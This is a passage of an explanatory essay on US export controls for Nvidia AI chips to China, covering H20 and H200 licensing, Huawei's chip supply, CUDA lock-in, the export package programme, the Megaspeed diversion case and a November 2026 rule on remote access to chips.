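When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. McGuire thought this was most likely a negotiating ploy to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, since "it would be foolish to turn down chips that would help them". He doubted that Beijing's main concern was hidden American access to the chips, because China still seemed to want Blackwells, which would carry the same risk. He said China's leaders might also have overestimated how many chips their own factories could make.

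### The H200

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This chip can do more than six times as much arithmetic per second as the H20, so it is good for training as well as inference. Sacks, still the White House adviser, said on 12 December that Beijing had worked out that the US planned to take customers from Huawei and was "rejecting our chips".

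That statement damaged the case for his own strategy. Selling China older chips to weaken Huawei only works if China's government lets its companies buy them, and Beijing had the same reason to protect Huawei that Washington had to weaken it. He could still have defended the offer as harmless to America, because China would have less compute if it refused the chips. But then Nvidia would not gain the market share that was supposed to justify the sales.

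Events in 2026 mostly matched his description. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports". So very few of the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counted in the first half of the year can have been licensed H200s. Most must have been other models or have reached China by other routes.

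Beijing softened its position slightly that month. The Information reported that officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cited analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. This is close to McGuire's earlier argument that China could protect the market for its own chips and also buy American ones.

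Washington had approved up to 100,000 H200s for each of the ten companies, or about a million in total, so Beijing's limit was the one that constrained purchases. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by late August. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (iFeng, 2026) reported that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter.

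Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, still only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), the Chinese business outlet Caixin thought the company's new management was more cautious about China than Huang, who had resigned the week before.

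Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Even at $20,000 each, they would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the sources' figure was too high.

Chinese companies want more American hardware than they can get. Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The card is a weaker product that complies with the export rules. If Nvidia delivers them all and Beijing lets them in, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in units could recover sharply, though each card would add less compute than an H200.

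### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

One argument is that export controls helped Huawei by sending it customers. While Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, they had little reason to accept Huawei's weaker chips and unfamiliar software. Once they could not, Huawei gained revenue, engineers who reported faults in its products, and a government determined to see it succeed. Its shipments in China nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026, while American restrictions limited Nvidia's supplies.

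Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, answered that China will build its own chips whatever America sells. The history supports his view of China's intentions. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and it kept favouring Huawei after Washington allowed sales of the H20 and H200. But controls could still have affected how fast China pursued that goal, and they may well have made Chinese companies more willing to help. Nobody knows whether plentiful American chips would have slowed Huawei down, because Beijing never let them in.

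Controls on manufacturing have had a clearer effect. McGuire pointed out that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. He said that after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, the company made no AI chips until 2024, when it made a substantially worse one. Huawei would be a far more serious rival to Nvidia if it could still use TSMC's factories.

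A ban on selling Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on selling manufacturing tools to Huawei limits how many chips it can make for them. By 2026 Schneider thought the controls on tools might matter more than the chip sales that got most of the attention. This view fits the evidence of a shortage. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run, but better machinery would.

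In 2025 McGuire thought the tightest limit on Huawei was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. America had restricted HBM exports to China, Huawei was using up its stockpile, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was struggling to produce a recent version. McGuire feared Washington relaxing this control more than any other. According to The Straits Times, Huawei has since begun to use its own memory, so the limit may be loosening anyway.

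He also worried about the chipmaking machines China could still buy. China cannot get the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which he considered the hardest equipment on earth to copy. But it could order many less advanced tools and make more of the kind of chips it already knew how to make. He did not expect this to be enough to catch Nvidia, but saw no reason to take the risk.

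Washington has been reluctant to tighten these controls. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which names firms that American companies need a licence to supply, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the department had added no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. If CXMT learns to make HBM in quantity, Huawei could have far more chips to sell, and Sacks's warning that it would win the customers America turns away would be more plausible than it was in 2025.

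## Does buying American chips keep a customer on American AI?

A sale that takes no business from Huawei today could still benefit the United States if the buyer stays with Nvidia once Huawei's chips improve. This is the lock-in argument, and it rests mainly on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Programs tuned for Nvidia's chips will not run well on another company's until engineers adapt them, so a customer who wants to switch has to pay for that work.

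### What CUDA holds in place

Most AI developers do not write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which can turn a description of a model into instructions for several makes of chip. The routines that engineers have tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware are hard to move to other chips, and so are the underlying libraries, which contain years of fixes. Every developer who reports a fault or publishes a faster routine makes Nvidia's chips more useful to other developers.

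According to Mowshowitz's May 2025 post on ChinaTalk, Huang concluded from this that America should sell chips to whoever wanted them, including China, and that it would lose the race if somebody built an alternative to CUDA. Sacks was more cautious about China but hoped for the same effect elsewhere. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, explained the model behind such hopes. A country that relies on foreign machines to print the finest circuits never develops its own suppliers and might need a decade to copy the machines if it lost access, so the seller can use that dependence as leverage.

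Heim, the compute researcher, appeared on the same podcast and agreed with part of this. He said that Huawei's software is worse because fewer people use it, and that companies used to Nvidia find it painful to switch. But he considered the pain a "one-time transition cost" that large companies had already shown they would accept. Google had moved to its own chips, and Anthropic was shifting more of its work to chips from Google and Amazon.

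A one-time cost also matters less to a bigger buyer. Suppose that switching to another chip takes $50 million of engineering and then cuts compute costs by 10%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on compute would recover the money in six months, while one that spends $10 million would need 50 years. Leaving CUDA should therefore be much harder for a university or a start-up than for Alibaba or a Gulf state's AI company, and the big buyers use most of the compute.

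The example assumes that the rival chip is available and saves money. In 2025, Huawei's chips were scarce and weaker than Nvidia's, which was reason enough for customers to prefer Nvidia. Nvidia's high sales are poor evidence of lock-in, since customers would have bought the better chip even if switching cost nothing.

Lock-in also weakens when customers expect the seller to exploit it. Miller asked of China, "how addicted are they willing to become?" Heim said that Chinese technology companies were buying Huawei's Ascends alongside Nvidia's chips because U.S. policy kept changing and they did not know when Washington would cut them off. In effect, they were taking on the work and expense of switching early. Beijing was also suspicious, and in the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives over an alleged "kill switch" in the H20 chip.

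Heim compared Nvidia's position to Volkswagen's. Volkswagen sold cars in China for decades and made a lot of money, but this did not stop the rise of its Chinese competitor BYD.

Where lock-in works, the influence goes to Nvidia, whose interests can differ from the US government's. Heim said he knew from many conversations that AI companies avoided publicly supporting export controls because they depended on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which was reducing its dependence on Nvidia, openly criticised chip sales to China.

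### Selling compute and renting it out

Heim's other objection was that sellers of chips have no say in how buyers use them. He would have been glad to sell China AI systems that did not repeat Communist Party propaganda, but he said "there are no values, no constraints that come with selling chips". Buyers of American chips also don't have to use American models unless their contract requires it. Mowshowitz noted that a customer can often change models by editing a few lines of code.

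If America wanted to let Chinese companies have computing power, Heim preferred that it rent them the power, which was legal at the time, rather than sell them chips. An American cloud company would keep the chips and could end the service if a customer turned out to be working for the military. America would also earn more, because both the cloud company and Nvidia would profit.

Renting out chips gives America more control but does not protect its compute lead. A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips and keep the weights after the contract ends. Heim himself worried most about the compute that China would gain in the next few years, whatever happened later.

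That was also the basis of Amodei's complaint that selling chips to China strengthens the models that compete with American ones. Miller said on the podcast that selling a tool generally helps the toolmaker and hurts the companies that compete with the tool's users. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, as Huang has in the opposite one. But the effect doesn't depend on Amodei's interests, and it reaches beyond China because anyone can download many of the best Chinese models.

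### Chinese models on American chips

In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) traced how Chinese models are used outside China. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. Much of this hardware now runs Chinese models. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American inference firms such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips, and Nvidia publishes material to help companies do so.

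Some of the money goes to China. Moonshot lets others run its Kimi K3 model, but a company that does so with more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with Moonshot.

The table follows a request from a company in Brazil to an AI model. It compares the June 2025 version of Sacks's test, which counts chips, with Krishnan's idea of counting tokens, which the table groups by the model's country of origin.

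| What answers the request | Counting chips | Counting tokens | Who can cut off the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model on Microsoft's Nvidia chips | American | American | OpenAI or Microsoft |
| Kimi K3 on an American cloud company's Nvidia chips | American | Chinese | The cloud company |
| Kimi K3 on the Brazilian company's own Nvidia chips | American | Chinese | Nobody outside Brazil |
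| Kimi K3 on a Chinese cloud company's Huawei chips | Chinese | Chinese | The Chinese cloud company |

If American firms design nearly all deployed AI chips, America already passes the June test and would still pass if every customer abroad switched to Kimi K3. The October version also counts models, so it would reflect the switch. Measuring share by chips or by tokens gives the same result for the second and third rows, even though an American company controls the service in only one of them.

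Sacks could fairly answer that the second row is a tolerable result for America. Nvidia and the cloud company make money, the user's data need not go to China, and Moonshot cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. If American clouds refused to host Chinese models, some customers would run them on their own machines. But American developers still lose revenue that would pay for their next models. The chips also help Chinese models spread, because China cannot make enough chips of its own to serve users abroad.

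### The export package

The administration's answer is to sell the layers together. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export the "full stack". Groups of companies propose packages of hardware, cloud services, models, applications and security measures, and the government supports the packages it selects with loans, faster export licences and diplomacy.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, supported the programme but argued that it should favour cloud services run by American companies. A cloud customer pays a subscription and comes to rely on the provider's tools and applications as well as its chips, all of which a Chinese competitor would have to replace. If a customer buys only hardware, Chinese companies can still supply the software that runs on it. This is a better argument for lock-in than one based on CUDA alone, though it ties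 the customer to the cloud more than to any model, since Amazon's cloud also offers DeepSeek.

The programme has little money for its ambitions. The two agencies likely to finance it can commit about $305 billion over six years, which must also cover energy, transport and other projects. By comparison, IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Demand is also uncertain. A 1-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya has reportedly stalled. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria want American technology without depending on America, so a package designed to be hard to leave may put them off.

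The programme also started slowly. The Commerce Department was supposed to ask companies for proposals by 21 October 2025 and was months late when IFP published its advice. American companies were expanding abroad anyway. In 2025 they accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States, so a rising American share would not by itself show that the programme worked. IFP recommended tracking how heavily the exported data centres are used and whether customers renew their cloud contracts. Renewals would be the most direct evidence of lock-in, but any contracts signed under the programme are too recent to provide it.

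### Counting server racks

A customer's loyalty to American AI is of little use if America does not know who the customer is. In May 2025 Sacks dismissed worries that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China. He said AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an auditor can "just visit the data center and count server racks". He later repeated the point in remarks quoted by PC Gamer.

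Mowshowitz called this reply terrifying. The valuable parts of a rack are much smaller than the rack, so counting racks does not prove that the right chips are inside. He worried even more about remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over the internet. An auditor could confirm that every chip was in place without knowing that a Chinese company was using all of them.

Schneider doubted that Washington could carry out even the simple count. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export-control official, had told him in 2022 that the Commerce Department had two people in China to inspect sites, and Schneider said the budget had barely grown since. Sacks's method is more plausible for a few big sites run by well-known American companies than for many small buyers whose owners and customers are hard to identify. Most of the Abu Dhabi campus was meant to be run by such companies.

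The administration recognised the problem of remote users in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, required Chinese buyers to screen their customers themselves and keep unauthorised ones out.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered data-centre company with close ties to China, became the main test of these objections. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* It installed servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

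American officials also suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Yet two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. No charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026, and most of the allegations come from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

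The case counts against Sacks's reply even if Nvidia is right about every chip. Nvidia at first failed to find more than a third of the chips, so counting them is harder than Sacks suggested. Even a perfect count would have confirmed only that Megaspeed held the chips, not that Chinese customers were using them. Grunewald estimates that mainland China received about 40,000 H200s under the licences Trump allowed from December 2025. Megaspeed alone bought more than three times as many chips.

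Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He was out for about two weeks before Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, according to Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*. For years he had said that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but he did not repeat that assurance when he testified to the House in December, as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) noted.

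ChinaTalk's contributors thought the scandal confirmed what they had said before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, accused Nvidia of lobbying for years to let China use its best chips through smuggling and remote access, and said this had badly hurt America's position in the race.

### How many restricted chips does China use?

SemiAnalysis, which had defended the Gulf deals on condition that security was tight, now gives one of the highest estimates of chip diversion to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. At the 2 kilowatts per chip implied by Heim's figures for the Abu Dhabi campus, that would be enough power for 750,000 B200s.

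Some of the evidence is public trade data. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of that gap arises innocently, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records the country it ships them to. The figures also include ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much. It values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy some 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each held eight. The trade data therefore make large-scale diversion likely but support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private sources.

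Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figure of about a third is compatible with this, since it covers smuggled chips but not those rented abroad.

All of these chips count as American in the June version of Sacks's test, even though they reduce the American compute lead.

### The November 2026 rule

The scandal divided the administration. Schifrin (2026) reported on 13 November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips. Two days later BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, announced a rule on remote access. Unusually, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

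Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American export rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau.

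The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a contract. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

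The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. IFP wanted the export programme to concentrate on Brazil and Indonesia, among other markets. The exception gives American cloud companies an advantage over local buyers in those two countries, which fits IFP's preference for cloud services and Heim's preference for renting. But the licence requirement revives the complaint that Sacks and others made against the diffusion rule, that Washington was treating friendly countries as suspects. The new rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, a year and a half after the Commerce Department said it would.

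SemiAnalysis cites reports that Nvidia reacted quickly to the rule by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. These are lost or delayed sales for Nvidia. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick nevertheless expect the rule to help American developers widen their lead. Sacks's critics had wanted Washington to give up chip sales in exchange for a wider lead.

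Enforcement may be harder than the wording suggests, because the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. McGuire, the former official, also said the government's separate decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List had "ZERO effect" because the notice left out the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). SemiAnalysis pointed out in December that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States, own the chips in them and use them from abroad.
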